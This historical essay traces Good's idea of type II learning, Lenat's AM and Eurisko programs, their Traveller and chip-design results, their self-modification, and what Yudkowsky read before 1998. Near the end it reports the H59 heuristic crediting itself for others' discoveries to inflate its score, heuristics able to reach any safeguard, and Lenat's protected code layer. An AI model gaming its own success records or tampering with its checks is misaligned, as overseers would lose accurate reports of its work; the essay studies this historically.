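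Good's 1959 lecture comes closer to the idea of seed AI in a passage unrelated to the intelligence explosion. He defined learning as changing a procedure, based on experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II, and improving that method is type II learning. He allowed for further types above it. The month before, McCarthy had asked for an improving mechanism that could itself be improved.

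Good also suggested that an automaton could reward itself whenever it found a better way of classifying its experiences, and so improve without doing anything in the outside world. It would need a way to recognise a better classification, such as a measure of how simple a description is, but he said such a measure was hard to provide.

The lecture describes both a learner that improves how it learns and an explosion of machine intelligence, but Good didn't use one to explain the other. Neither the lecture nor the 1965 paper describes a machine that reads its own program. In the design he favoured, most of the machine's knowledge would be stored in the strengths of its connections, so it would have learned little from reading its program.

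By definition, the intelligence explosion in Good's 1965 paper starts far above human level. Chalmers notes that in principle a much less intelligent system could start the process if it could improve itself or design better systems, but he finds it far from obvious that any such system exists. Good believed that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, since what a baby learns before it can speak is more remarkable than anything it learns later. But in his account, people would build and teach such a machine, and it would begin designing machines only after it had surpassed human intelligence.

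## How Lenat's Eurisko worked and what it discovered, 1976 to 1983

In 1976 Douglas Lenat finished a doctorate at Stanford with a program called AM (Automated Mathematician), which started from elementary set theory and looked for more mathematics, with no particular problem to solve. AM did surprisingly well for a while and then began producing mostly nonsense. Lenat spent the next six years on a successor, Eurisko, which was supposed to find new heuristics as well as new concepts. In Good's terms, it was an attempt at type II learning, in which a program improves its own method of learning.

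### AM and why it stopped working

AM began with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists and union, and 243 heuristics. As Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, explained, each concept had about 20 slots to fill in, including examples, generalisations and conjectures, so AM had about 2,000 small tasks from the start. It kept them on an agenda, ranked by the reasons for doing each one, and worked on the task at the top. One series of tasks went like this:

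1. AM looked for examples of equal sets. A heuristic told it to test random pairs, and hardly any were equal.
2. A second heuristic applied whenever more than 90% of the cases tried were failures. It put a new task on the agenda, to find a more general version of the concept.
3. A third heuristic loosened the definition. AM's test for equality compared the first elements of two sets and then the rest, and the heuristic removed one of these comparisons. This produced two new concepts, "has the same first element as" and "has the same length as".

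The second of these is close to the idea of number, because length is what all collections of three things have in common. AM went on to find the natural numbers and arithmetic. Another heuristic was to study the inputs that give an operation an extreme result. Applying it to "divisors of" led AM to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM also conjectured from examples that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, but didn't prove it.

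In its longest run, an hour of computing, AM defined 200 new concepts, about half of them reasonable. Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but that no automated super-mathematicians followed.

As AM moved further into number theory, it started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat told a journalist that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10% (Johnson 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). His first explanation was that AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so it had only set-theory heuristics to guide it. It had defined pairs of neighbouring primes in terms of primes, primes in terms of divisors, and so on down through multiplication and addition to the union of sets, the first concept in the chain that came with any heuristics.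 Lenat's Stanford colleague Russell Greiner (1981) also pointed out, in *Overview of EURISKO*, that AM could never reason about its own internal functions, much less change them.

The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject for the program to explore. Lenat tried this in 1976, letting AM's heuristics work on each other, and the results were repeatedly terrible. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explained why. AM had been altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. For example, its definition of a set of sets was a short test that something is a set and that all its members are sets. By replacing "set" with "list" throughout, AM got a definition of a list of lists. Such changes usually produced something sensible because Lisp suits mathematics so well that useful mathematical ideas have short definitions in it. Lenat now thought AM's success looked much more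 like a fluke.

Lisp has no such close relationship with heuristics. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of which were more than a page long. A small change to a page of code nearly always broke it. McCarthy had raised the same problem about Friedberg's program in 1958.

Lenat solved this by breaking the heuristics into small labelled pieces called slots. When many heuristics had code in common, he gave that code its own slot. Many ended by printing a message, for instance, so he moved the messages into a slot called ThenFinallyPrint. As he added slots, the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the old methods of altering and combining code began to produce useful heuristics. Lenat didn't consider this approach until 1979. He acknowledged that the computer scientist Saul Amarel had predicted both the problem and the solution many years earlier.

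### The design of Eurisko

Eurisko stored everything it worked with as units. A unit is the record for one concept, and its slots are named fields. The unit for a weapon in a war game, the energy gun, included these:

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical game object | The classes it belongs to |
| Worth | 100, initially 500 | How useful energy guns are to a ship |
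| MyWorth | 400, initially 500 | How useful this unit has been to Eurisko |
| Rarity | 1 in 9 | Of nine weapons examined, one was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | Who or what made the unit |

Worth scores ran from 0 to 1,000. In the table, the energy gun's Worth fell to 100 because simulated battles had shown that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless. Its MyWorth fell because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons and had found little of value.

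Units passed information to one another. Any fact that Lenat or the program added to the unit for weapon types automatically applied to energy guns. Each kind of slot also had its own unit. The unit for the IsA slot recorded that its inverse was Examples, so when Eurisko listed the energy gun as a weapon, it also added the energy gun to the examples of weapons. Because slots were units, the program could reason about them and create new slots.

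AM had a single agenda, but Eurisko had one for each broad topic, such as games or number theory. It worked in three nested loops, each of which selected something, executed it and then reviewed the result:

- **Topics.** Eurisko picked a topic and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days. Lenat wanted it to persist because a field often seems to stagnate between bursts of discovery, and a program that gave up at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries.
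- **Tasks.** Within a topic, it rechecked the reasons for the top task on the agenda. If they had gone stale and the task's rating had fallen below that of the next one, it put the task back and tried again. It didn't need to recheck the whole list, because ratings almost never rose. After running a task, it reviewed how long the task had taken and what it had achieved. A failed task usually went back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed.
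- **Heuristics.** For each task, it gathered the heuristics attached to the relevant concept and to more general concepts above it. A quick test ruled out most of the unsuitable ones and a slower test checked the rest. Eurisko ran those that passed and recorded the time, the space used and any new units.

The heuristics were units too, with slots for their conditions, actions, worth and past performance, so a heuristic could work on other heuristics just as it worked on numbers or weapons. One rule was to make more specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. In AM this rule had led from composing two functions to composing a function with itself. Eurisko could also apply it to other heuristics, and once applied it to the rule itself.

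For forty years, outsiders had to rely mostly on Lenat's papers for all this, because he kept the source code to himself. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame reported finding the code among Lenat's old Stanford files (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, 2023). Another enthusiast has since run the program with almost no changes, and seveno4's *EURISKO* explains how to do so on a modern revival of Lenat's version of Lisp.

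### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The battles are tactically simple, so the player with the better-designed fleet usually wins. Designing a ship involves about 50 choices, such as armour, engines and weapons, with roughly ten options for each, so there are about 10⁵⁰ possible ships. A fleet can have up to 100 ships.

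Lenat had never played the game. He added 146 units by hand to describe its rules and equipment, along with three heuristics for running simulated battles. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had used a standard optimisation method, linear programming, and had concluded that about twenty giant ships were best. Eurisko then repeated the following steps:

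1. It altered an existing fleet, discarding any design that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between two and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and framed several possible design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner.
4. It tested these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others.
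5. It used the successful rules to guide later alterations.

The alterations were random at first, but patterns soon emerged. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. Eurisko also found a general rule that the best choice in this game is nearly always close to an extreme, but not at it. The final fleet had 96 of a possible 100 ships, with agility just above the minimum.

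By the time Lenat wrote up the work in 1982, Eurisko had spent about 1,300 hours of computing on the game. Johnson put the number of simulated battles at about 10,000, which would average about eight minutes each. After every 12 hours or so of computing, usually in the morning after a night's run, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and raised the scores of those he liked.

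The national tournament took place in San Mateo, California, on the weekend of 4 July 1981. Most players brought about twenty large ships with light armour, high agility and one enormous gun each. Most of Eurisko's ships were slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. Lenat described how a typical battle went:

| | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
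| After the first exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After the second | 70 | 11 |
| After the fourth | 46 | 1 |

Eurisko lost far more ships than its opponent in each exchange, but its ships were cheap. In the first exchange, it lost about 16% of its fleet and the opponent lost 25%. The opponent then had fewer guns to fire in the second, and the gap widened, with Eurisko losing 14% and the opponent 27%. A fifth exchange destroyed the last enemy ship.

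Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and the later ones, up to the final, gave up within a round or two. The other finalist also had slow, heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, so a human player had reached much the same design without Eurisko's help. But he had nothing to match one of Eurisko's special ships, a tiny, unarmed vessel so agile that ordinary ships couldn't hit it. Under the rules, Lenat could leave this ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and effectively start the battle again as often as he liked. When Lenat pointed this out, his opponent surrendered.

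The idea for the ship came from a simulated battle in which one side lost everything except a lifeboat, which survived round after round. Lenat's 1983 account doesn't make clear who recognised its value. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, an earlier paper by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, says that Eurisko hadn't fully recognised the lifeboat's value, and that Lenat noticed it one morning and made sure the fleet included one. Eurisko then searched for a ship that could destroy such a lifeboat and found an odd one with no armour, very slow engines and a single weapon that was easy to aim.

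Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He wrote that Eurisko had produced all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them. He said he had recognised the rest himself and caught errors that would otherwise have wasted huge amounts of time. He believed that neither could have won alone. The split is a personal estimate, since he didn't describe any run without his morning reviews that would show how far Eurisko could have got by itself.

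The organisers changed the rules after 1981, banning repairs among other things. For a regional tournament in February 1982, they announced about a dozen changes only a couple of days in advance. Battles now ended after 40 exchanges of fire, and the player who had done the most monetary damage won. Eurisko designed a large ship with huge weapons and no defences. The winning fleet had 40 of them, so the player could send out one per exchange, lose it, and still do more monetary damage than the enemy.

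For the national tournament that July, most of Eurisko's ships were very fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the 1981 design. The fleet won again. Many of the old designs had become useless or illegal, but most of the general rules, including the one about near-extremes, still applied. The second victory is better evidence of learning than the first, because the details of the game had changed and Eurisko could still reuse what it had found. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

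### Loopholes

Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers hadn't foreseen, not anything fundamental about naval warfare. The clearest example involved the rule for hits that injured a ship's crew, which cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first such hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

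Most of the ships also carried a single laser that was useless as a weapon. It was there only to absorb some of the enemy's fire, which it could do because of how the rules distributed damage. The unhittable ship was valuable mainly because the 1981 rules allowed endless repairs. The strategy of building many cheap, well-armoured ships was less of a trick, but it too depended on how the game priced armour and guns. Lenat thought that little of what Eurisko found would apply to real ships.

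None of this counted against the wins, since the aim was to win under the tournament's rules. Lenat thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had even helped. Human players designed fleets by analogy with real warfare, while Eurisko had few preconceptions about what makes a good fleet.

### Mathematics and other subjects

Lenat also set Eurisko to work on mathematics, AM's old subject. It began with the same set-theory concepts as AM but only 50 heuristics. Lenat and two colleagues had condensed these by hand from AM's 243, and they covered most of what the originals had done. Eurisko rediscovered many of AM's results. It also discovered most of its number-theory concepts, which Lenat then tidied by hand, for example by replacing a slow factoring method with a fast one. The system held about 200 mathematical concepts when its main run began.

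In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered another 1,000 concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, a judgement that people later confirmed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, about one for every 45 hours of computing, and seven were useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was to look for a fast way of computing an inverse operation before using it even once. It came from comparing multiplication, which is quick, with finding all the factorisations of a number, which is slow. Four of the seven new slots were for use only in heuristics, such as a slot for conjectures that a heuristic should make.

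But Lenat reported that Eurisko had found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He had originally attributed AM's failure to its inability to find such heuristics, so Eurisko had not solved AM's problem in mathematics. He suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields so thoroughly that simple methods had little left to find, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly.

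Eurisko did better with simulated animals that competed and reproduced. The animals hardly improved when their mutations were random. Eurisko then noticed which changes tended to go together in successful animals and used these patterns to guide later mutations, and the simulation progressed much faster. In one case, a single generation produced an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. Lenat had no evidence that real evolution works this way.

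In a project on Lisp itself, Eurisko compared two standard functions, EQ and EQUAL. EQ tests whether two items are the same object in memory, and EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents. Eurisko conjectured correctly that EQ is a special case of EQUAL. One of its heuristics suggested making EQUAL try the EQ test first. This made EQUAL faster, which surprised Lenat because the function should already have been quick when its two inputs were identical. Eurisko had exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp, and its maintainers promptly fixed it.

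### Chip design

The chip project began in July 1981, when Lenat teamed up with William Sutherland and James Gibbons. Gibbons had found a way to build multilayer circuits, which they called "high-rise chips". Nobody yet had much experience designing them, so Lenat had no expert heuristics to copy.

In the first of three experiments, Eurisko combined regions of silicon and worked out how electric charges would move through them. It quickly produced several well-known devices, including the standard types of transistor. Lenat and colleagues weren't surprised, because they had chosen the program's building blocks so that these devices would be easy to find.

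They then switched to a simpler model in which a circuit was a three-dimensional arrangement of tiles. Each tile was metal, insulator, a neutral "channel", or one of two types of treated silicon, n and p. A basic switch has a channel tile between two n tiles, with a metal tile above the channel. A high voltage on the metal connects the two n tiles. If the outer tiles are p instead, a low voltage connects them.

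In the second experiment, Eurisko searched this space without heuristics for thousands of hours over about a month and found very little. One apparent success, a compact flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit), relied on a loophole that, unlike those in Traveller, was in Eurisko's own simulation. While modifying its own code, Eurisko had introduced a bug that made it treat the right-hand edge of the circuit as joined to the left-hand edge upside down. The design would work if built on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist, but it was not practical to manufacture.

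For the third experiment, the team gave Eurisko about a hundred heuristics. Each design now took about 30 seconds instead of 0.9, but six of the first twelve were valuable. All six came from one heuristic, which recommended making things more symmetrical. The most important of them developed in stages:

1. Eurisko added a second metal tile below the channel of an ordinary n switch. A high voltage on either piece of metal now connected the n tiles, so the device computed OR.
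2. It did the same with p tiles. A low voltage on either piece of metal connected them, so they were connected unless both voltages were high. This is the function called NAND.
3. It placed a pair of n tiles and a pair of p tiles around one channel, at right angles to each other, with a single metal tile above.
4. It added a second metal tile below. The device could now compute OR and NAND at the same time.

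The final device used seven tiles, but copies of it could share tiles with their neighbours, so each needed only about four in a large array. Lenat and his colleagues found this extremely unintuitive. In April 1982 Gibbons made the device in his laboratory and it worked. It is the strongest of Eurisko's discoveries because it didn't depend on a quirk of a simulation or a rulebook. But Gibbons had already invented one of the six devices independently and used it in the first high-rise chip.

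It is hard to say how much the heuristics helped overall, because the published figures disagree. Lenat and colleagues put the success rate without heuristics at less than one in a billion in one place and at one in 10,000 in another. They can't have measured the first figure, since even 5,000 hours at 0.9 seconds per design would produce only 20 million designs. With heuristics, they reported one success in ten. At that rate, Eurisko would have needed about five minutes to find a valuable device, compared with two and a half hours without heuristics at the one-in-10,000 rate. But in 1983 Lenat wrote that only about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device, so the early rate may not have lasted.

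## How far Eurisko improved itself, and why it stalled

Lenat wanted Eurisko to work on its own program as it worked on numbers or warships, so he had to represent the program in a form Eurisko could use. He planned to write a unit for every function in Eurisko and every Lisp function that these relied on. By 1983 he had covered 200 common Lisp functions, about half of Eurisko's own functions and all of its slots. Lenat admitted that this fell far short of the plan, but it was enough for Eurisko to gather data on its own code and change some of it.

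### Changes to code, heuristics and slots

After Eurisko conjectured that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, it went through its own code exchanging one for the other. Replacing EQUAL with EQ saves time, but it causes an error wherever the program needs to recognise two separate copies of a list as equal. Lenat had chosen between the two tests fairly carefully, so most of these replacements introduced bugs, and most of those in the other direction were useless. Occasionally one was an improvement. Eurisko also had a general heuristic for replacing a function with a faster one that can often do the same job, and from it derived a specific rule about using EQ to save time.

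The same project also caused some damage. Eurisko defined the class of items for which EQ and EQUAL always agree, which Lisp programmers call atoms. It could then overwrite parts of atoms, which wrecked the Lisp environment it was running in, and Lenat found this hard to prevent. It also started using NCONC, which joins two lists by altering the first one, in place of APPEND, which makes a copy. NCONC is faster, but other parts of the program may still need the original list. After these problems, Eurisko defined a class of fast but dangerous functions, a concept Lenat thought Lisp programmers would find useful.

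Eurisko learned more from a failed attempt to improve a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and Eurisko followed another heuristic, which was to try generalising anything with such a record. H12's quick test for relevance had several conditions joined by AND, and Eurisko replaced AND with OR, so that meeting any one of them was enough. The new version passed the quick test much more often but the slow test no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it.

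It then created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. These included never replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, never generalising a quick test, and never changing the main connective in any slot. Most were bound to be wrong or too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time and kept detailed records of the results. In the end it permanently kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of the one about quick tests. This process was type II learning in Good's sense.

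Eurisko also added new slots. When it began designing chips, the Parts slot became overloaded, because some devices had hundreds of parts. Eurisko had one heuristic for deciding to divide a kind of slot, which applied when it held three times as many entries as the average, and another for finding ways to divide it. It replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, wires and the various regions of silicon. In mathematics, it created three slots for conditions that kept coming up, such as when a supposedly new function turned out to be the same as the one it came from. After creating a slot for conjectures, it added two more to record how often a heuristic had used that slot and how often the attempt had failed.

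Eurisko rarely created new slots, but Lenat considered creating them one of the most important things it could do in the long run. He compared a set of slots to a vocabulary, which makes some thoughts easy to express and others hard.

### Bugs in the improver

Lenat had also represented Eurisko's control structure as units, so the program could change how it chose topics, tasks and heuristics. Some changes at this level worked. Eurisko once split its agenda for games in two, one for Traveller and one for everything else, and merged them again days later when it was running out of things to try in Traveller. It could also choose among several methods of running its heuristics, and occasionally put together a new one. But Lenat reported that Eurisko's attempts to modify the control code itself had "always resulted in bugs". He attributed this to the program's inadequate grasp of programming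 and of how learning works.

The control units were still useful for other purposes, such as helping Eurisko explain what it was doing when a user asked. Eurisko also had records of how long each function normally took, so it could detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop. These records revealed a common fault in the heuristics it had written: the test meant to be quick took longer than the slow one.

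One of Eurisko's two best-known failures involved H59, one of the first heuristics it created. H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so good. When he monitored it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing. A program that promotes rules according to its records of their success will also promote a rule that happens to alter those records in its own favor, even if no part of the program has that as a goal.

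H59 was hard to guard against because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually put a little code in a protected layer that the rest of the system couldn't modify. This worked, but it meant that Eurisko couldn't improve part of its own improving mechanism, which McCarthy had wanted to be improvable. A recent survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), includes AM and Eurisko in its history of the subject and concludes that a system needs robust ways to evaluate and verify its changes if it is to keep improving itself.

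Lenat thought the other failure was even stranger. During what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic was machine-made too, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first. If it had deleted them in a different order, it might have lost the lessons from H12 and much else it had learned.

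### Lenat's diagnosis

Most of Eurisko's bad changes were much more ordinary than these. Lenat traced them to the form in which the program stored its code. His explanation, which also covers AM's decline, runs as follows:

1. A large program has thousands of pieces that depend on one another, so an arbitrary change is far more likely to break it than to improve it.
2. AM and Eurisko changed code in simple ways, such as dropping a condition or substituting one function for another, with little regard for what the code did. This can work well only if a large share of such changes happen to produce something sensible.
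3. In AM they did at first, while its definitions were short. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the changes mostly stopped working.
4. Heuristics were too long from the start, and simple changes worked on them only after Lenat had divided them among many slots.
5. The pieces would not stay short for ever. As Eurisko moved into new subjects, its slots would fill up unless it kept adding new kinds. By 1983 there was about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics that it found.

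Slots also helped because all the code in a given slot did the same kind of job, so the slot indicated what kind of code Eurisko was changing. For example, code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts always created new units, usually by copying an existing one and modifying it slightly, and took about ten seconds per unit. In the Lisp project, Eurisko succeeded only with functions that Lenat had broken up into slots like this, rather than left as single blocks of code.

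That contrast is decent evidence for the diagnosis, though Lenat didn't run the same heuristics in both forms and compare the results. He also listed conditions for successful automated discovery, including a largely unexplored subject, a way to run experiments and a suitable representation. Eurisko did best in Traveller and chip design, the subjects that most fully met these conditions. But Lenat admitted that the argument was circular, because he had derived the conditions from the same experiences he was using them to explain.

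Lenat and John Seely Brown reconsidered both programs in a 1984 paper called "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work". As Haase summarised it, they attributed the programs' success to a close match between the representation's form and its meaning, so that a small change in one usually produced a small, meaningful change in the other. They also asked where the meaning of AM's concepts lay. AM's concept of number shows why this is a fair question. AM had found a way to make any two lists of the same length identical by replacing every element with the letter T, so a list of three things became T, T, T. It had a class of lists containing only Ts, which Lenat, not the program, named "Numbers".

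Haase agreed with Lenat and Brown's explanation but thought they had left out half of it. A discovery program can keep going only if its new concepts can be used to make further concepts. But the heuristic that produced AM's lists of Ts could recognise only a few simple relationships between lists, such as having the same elements in a different order, and it could do nothing with the numbers it had helped to create. Haase pointed out that AM used this heuristic exactly once. It led to the program's most important discovery, but AM could never make another of the same kind.

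Lenat's original remedy for AM was to have heuristics that improved the other heuristics as the subject changed. By 1986 Haase thought this had apparently failed to keep the concepts usable, and that general-purpose heuristics had taken over that job. But he considered it unfair to condemn the idea completely, because even a program that always produces usable concepts will have more and more of them to choose from, and will need better heuristics to choose well.

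### From Eurisko to Cyc

In 1983 Lenat was still planning more work with Eurisko on chips, which he considered the most suitable subject, and research into how the program could find new slots. His next big project, though, was Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge with software for reasoning about it. According to LessWrong, he started it because Eurisko needed so many hand-written concepts and heuristics for each new subject. White_Flame adds that Lenat originally intended Cyc to supply knowledge to Eurisko, while Eurisko continued to make the discoveries.

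These later accounts by other people fit what Lenat reported at the time. One war game had required 146 new units. Eurisko also tried to model its users from clues such as how they typed, but it learned very little about them. Lenat said he wasn't surprised, because it had no deep model of human psychology to start from. He advised choosing unexplored subjects for a similar reason. He thought machines would have their main advantage there until they could match the breadth of human knowledge and the analogies that people draw from it.

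With Cyc, Lenat therefore reversed his original plan. He had hoped that a program with a modest amount of knowledge could learn the rest, including how to learn. He now expected that a program would need an enormous amount of knowledge before it could learn much by itself, and that people would have to enter most of it.

### How reliable is the record?

Nearly everything in this account comes from Lenat, and some of his colleagues thought he had left out too much. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found the techniques of AM, his first program, obscure despite its performance. They used AM to illustrate the general problem of AI researchers building large, impressive-looking programs without making the theory behind them clear, which left others with no stable base for further work.

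Lenat strongly agreed with their moral, although he wished they had examined somebody else's program. He said that AM's code had about 150 rules, some very big, because he had often combined several of the 243 published rules into one. He maintained that he had described AM's control structure correctly and that only his descriptions of the rules lacked detail, but this is a significant concession because most of AM's behavior came from its rules.

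The computer scientist Tom Dietterich also called AM a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase, by contrast, thought Lenat was unusual in AI for going back to a celebrated program and trying to explain why it had stopped working. Both have a point, since Lenat offered a detailed explanation but published few experiments that could separate one possible cause from another.

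Haase had spent some hours using Eurisko at Xerox, and the first version of his own program, Cyrano, copied most of Eurisko's control structure and representation. It reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. That suggests the basic method was sound in mathematics, but it doesn't test Eurisko's fleet or chip designs, or its work on its own heuristics.

Others had to take Lenat's word for those. In his thesis he had listed the files that readers would need if they wanted to "steal AM", but he didn't release Eurisko, and when people asked in later decades he said he had kept no copy of either program. By 2009 some programmers were wondering whether Eurisko had been another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching. The comparison has some force because Lenat reviewed the new heuristics in the mornings, and deciding which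 new rules to keep is a large part of improving a program's rules.

White_Flame eventually found the code by searching for the file names in that thesis. A password had protected the files until Lenat died. The code is dense and has few comments, but White_Flame thought it might be complete, and it runs with almost no changes, which supports this. It is now very hard to argue that Eurisko didn't exist or was only a mock-up.

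It is unclear whether Eurisko did everything Lenat reported, and nobody seems to have published a run that repeats his main results. In 2024 a post on a Traveller forum, *Eurisko lives*, reported that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later. It is also unclear which version they have. Lenat ran the tournament work on Xerox machines, and one of his Cyc programmers remembered that Lenat had worked there for three years inside a single saved memory image, full of forgotten leftovers that affected the code unpredictably. That image is almost certainly gone, so a faithful run of the Stanford files might behave differently from the program Lenat described, even if his description was accurate.

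### Did the gains compound?

If Lenat's reports are right, Eurisko improved itself, and some of its improvements were of the kind that recursive self-improvement requires. The rules it learned from H12 should have saved it from wasting time on similar changes to other heuristics. A new slot could keep code short, so later changes to that code were more likely to work. Lenat remarked that Eurisko would have run better if it had started with most of its new heuristics.

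It is much less clear that these gains sped up later ones. The most impressive acceleration was in fleet design and simulated evolution, where Eurisko used the patterns it found to guide later changes. But those patterns made it better at designing ships and animals, not noticeably better at discovering heuristics, and the rules from H12 were mostly about what to avoid.

Working on heuristics also took a lot of time. Eurisko itself detected that applying a heuristic to another heuristic usually took much longer than applying it to an ordinary concept. Lenat estimated that testing a new heuristic took about ten times as much effort, since the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic was any good. In mathematics, Eurisko rarely tried to find new heuristics and slots, but these attempts took up about a quarter of its time.

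Meanwhile, the search was getting harder. Haase pointed out that the number of possible new concepts is manageable if a program combines only the concepts it started with, but grows exponentially with each round if it can combine the new ones too. Many of the concepts Eurisko created also turned out to be equivalent to ones it already had. A few good heuristics would have to be extremely powerful to keep pace with this growth, and in mathematics Eurisko found none that Lenat considered powerful.

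Dividing Eurisko's heuristics into short pieces, called slots, did the most to help it modify itself. Lenat and his colleagues deserve most of the credit for this, because they spent years inventing the slots before Eurisko took up their method. If there was a loop in which each improvement made the next one easier, Lenat was part of it.

The published figures don't show whether Eurisko's new heuristics helped it find others faster. It found 11 valuable heuristics in about 500 hours of mathematics, but Lenat didn't report when it found each one. If every new heuristic had made it 5% faster at finding others, it would have been finding them about 1.7 times as fast by the end of the run as at the start, but with only 11 discoveries that would be hard to distinguish from luck. A better test would be to run the program again from the same point with its new heuristics removed, and see how much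 longer it took to find the next few.

Every unit in Eurisko had slots for its creator and its creation time, so a saved copy from one of the long runs would show which heuristics the program had written and when. If the Stanford files include such a copy, someone could check whether Eurisko wrote the later heuristics any faster.

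## What was in circulation after 1984, and what Yudkowsky read and wrote before 1998

Lenat published his main papers on Eurisko in *Artificial Intelligence*, a journal that few people outside universities could easily get. Yudkowsky heard of the program as a teenager and spent more than five years looking for those papers. Until he found them, he relied on what others had written about Eurisko, and he wrote his first account of seed AI during that time.

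### The search for Lenat's papers

In December 1996 somebody on a mailing list suggested looking for a shortcut to creativity in the code of a program that Yudkowsky identified as Eurisko. He said that practically any popular account of AI described it, but that he hadn't been able to find any of its internal details.

He got them almost three years later. On 7 December 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *EURISKO article obtained*, announced that he had a copy of "The Nature of Heuristics", which he had wanted since he was about fourteen. He had hoped to learn whether Eurisko's architecture contained any fundamental ideas "not visible in the secondhand accounts". The next day Yudkowsky added that he had emailed Lenat and got no reply, and that a university where he was briefly a student didn't have the journal. (So Scientific American's report that he never attended college isn't quite right.)

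Yudkowsky also said that he didn't have the 1983 article, in which Lenat described Eurisko's design and results. But in *Resend* (1999), he reported that he had looked through the package again and found "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work" and two more parts of "The Nature of Heuristics". One of these, part three, is the 1983 article.

The dates limit what Yudkowsky can have taken from Lenat. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) already had sections called "Seed AIs" and "Self-enhancement and domino enhancement" fifteen months before he obtained Lenat's papers. If the 1998 text resembles some technical detail of Eurisko, he must have worked it out himself or learned it secondhand. Version 2, from May 2000, could have drawn on the papers directly, because he had them by then.

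The general idea of Eurisko could have influenced Yudkowsky much earlier. In the post of 7 December 1999, he called it the "current record holder in seed AI" and said it had held the record since 1982. He was applying his own term in retrospect, but his hunt for an article from the age of fourteen shows that he took the program seriously.

He hadn't seen the source code but said he knew where to find a paper printout. Another subscriber, Brian Williams, believed that a friend had got a copy from Lenat and used it to build a chat program. If either was right, some of the code survived outside Lenat's files in the 1990s.

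### What the popular accounts left out

Readers could learn a lot about Eurisko from Johnson's 1984 article without reading Lenat's papers. Johnson explained how heuristics could work on other heuristics, and reported that Eurisko had modified parts of its own Lisp code to make them more efficient. He also described a heuristic that assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries, and others that triggered themselves in an endless loop.

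According to Lenat, the rewriting usually did no good and often caused bugs, but Johnson mentioned only that there were bugs to work out, as with any program.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, wrote about Eurisko twice. In *Space and Advanced Technology* (1984), he told members of a space-settlement society that Eurisko used heuristics to judge and modify its heuristics and to notice when it needed new ones. He added that its ability to discover new ways of representing knowledge was still "sharply limited". This summarized the problem well, since Lenat thought that Eurisko would stall unless it kept finding new kinds of slot.

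Drexler (1986) left that warning out of his better-known account in *Engines of Creation*, where he conceded only that the program had "shortcomings". He described the Traveller tournaments accurately, including the 60/40 split of the credit, and treated the credit-taking heuristic as a parasite, to be expected wherever heuristics evolve and compete. He wrote that Lenat dealt with parasites by giving Eurisko heuristics for getting rid of them, but didn't mention that Lenat also had to put some code where the heuristics couldn't reach it.

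These accounts would have given Yudkowsky the impression that the program improved its own methods and had surprised its maker, but little idea of why it stopped. He didn't say in December 1999 which secondhand accounts he had used, so Johnson and Drexler are only possible sources.

*Engines of Creation* also describes a feedback loop. Drexler expected successors to Eurisko to suggest designs to human engineers, then to do more and more of the work, and finally to pull ahead on their own. Automated engineering would speed the development of assemblers, molecular machines that build things atom by atom. Assemblers would then build much faster AI hardware, which would speed up engineering further.

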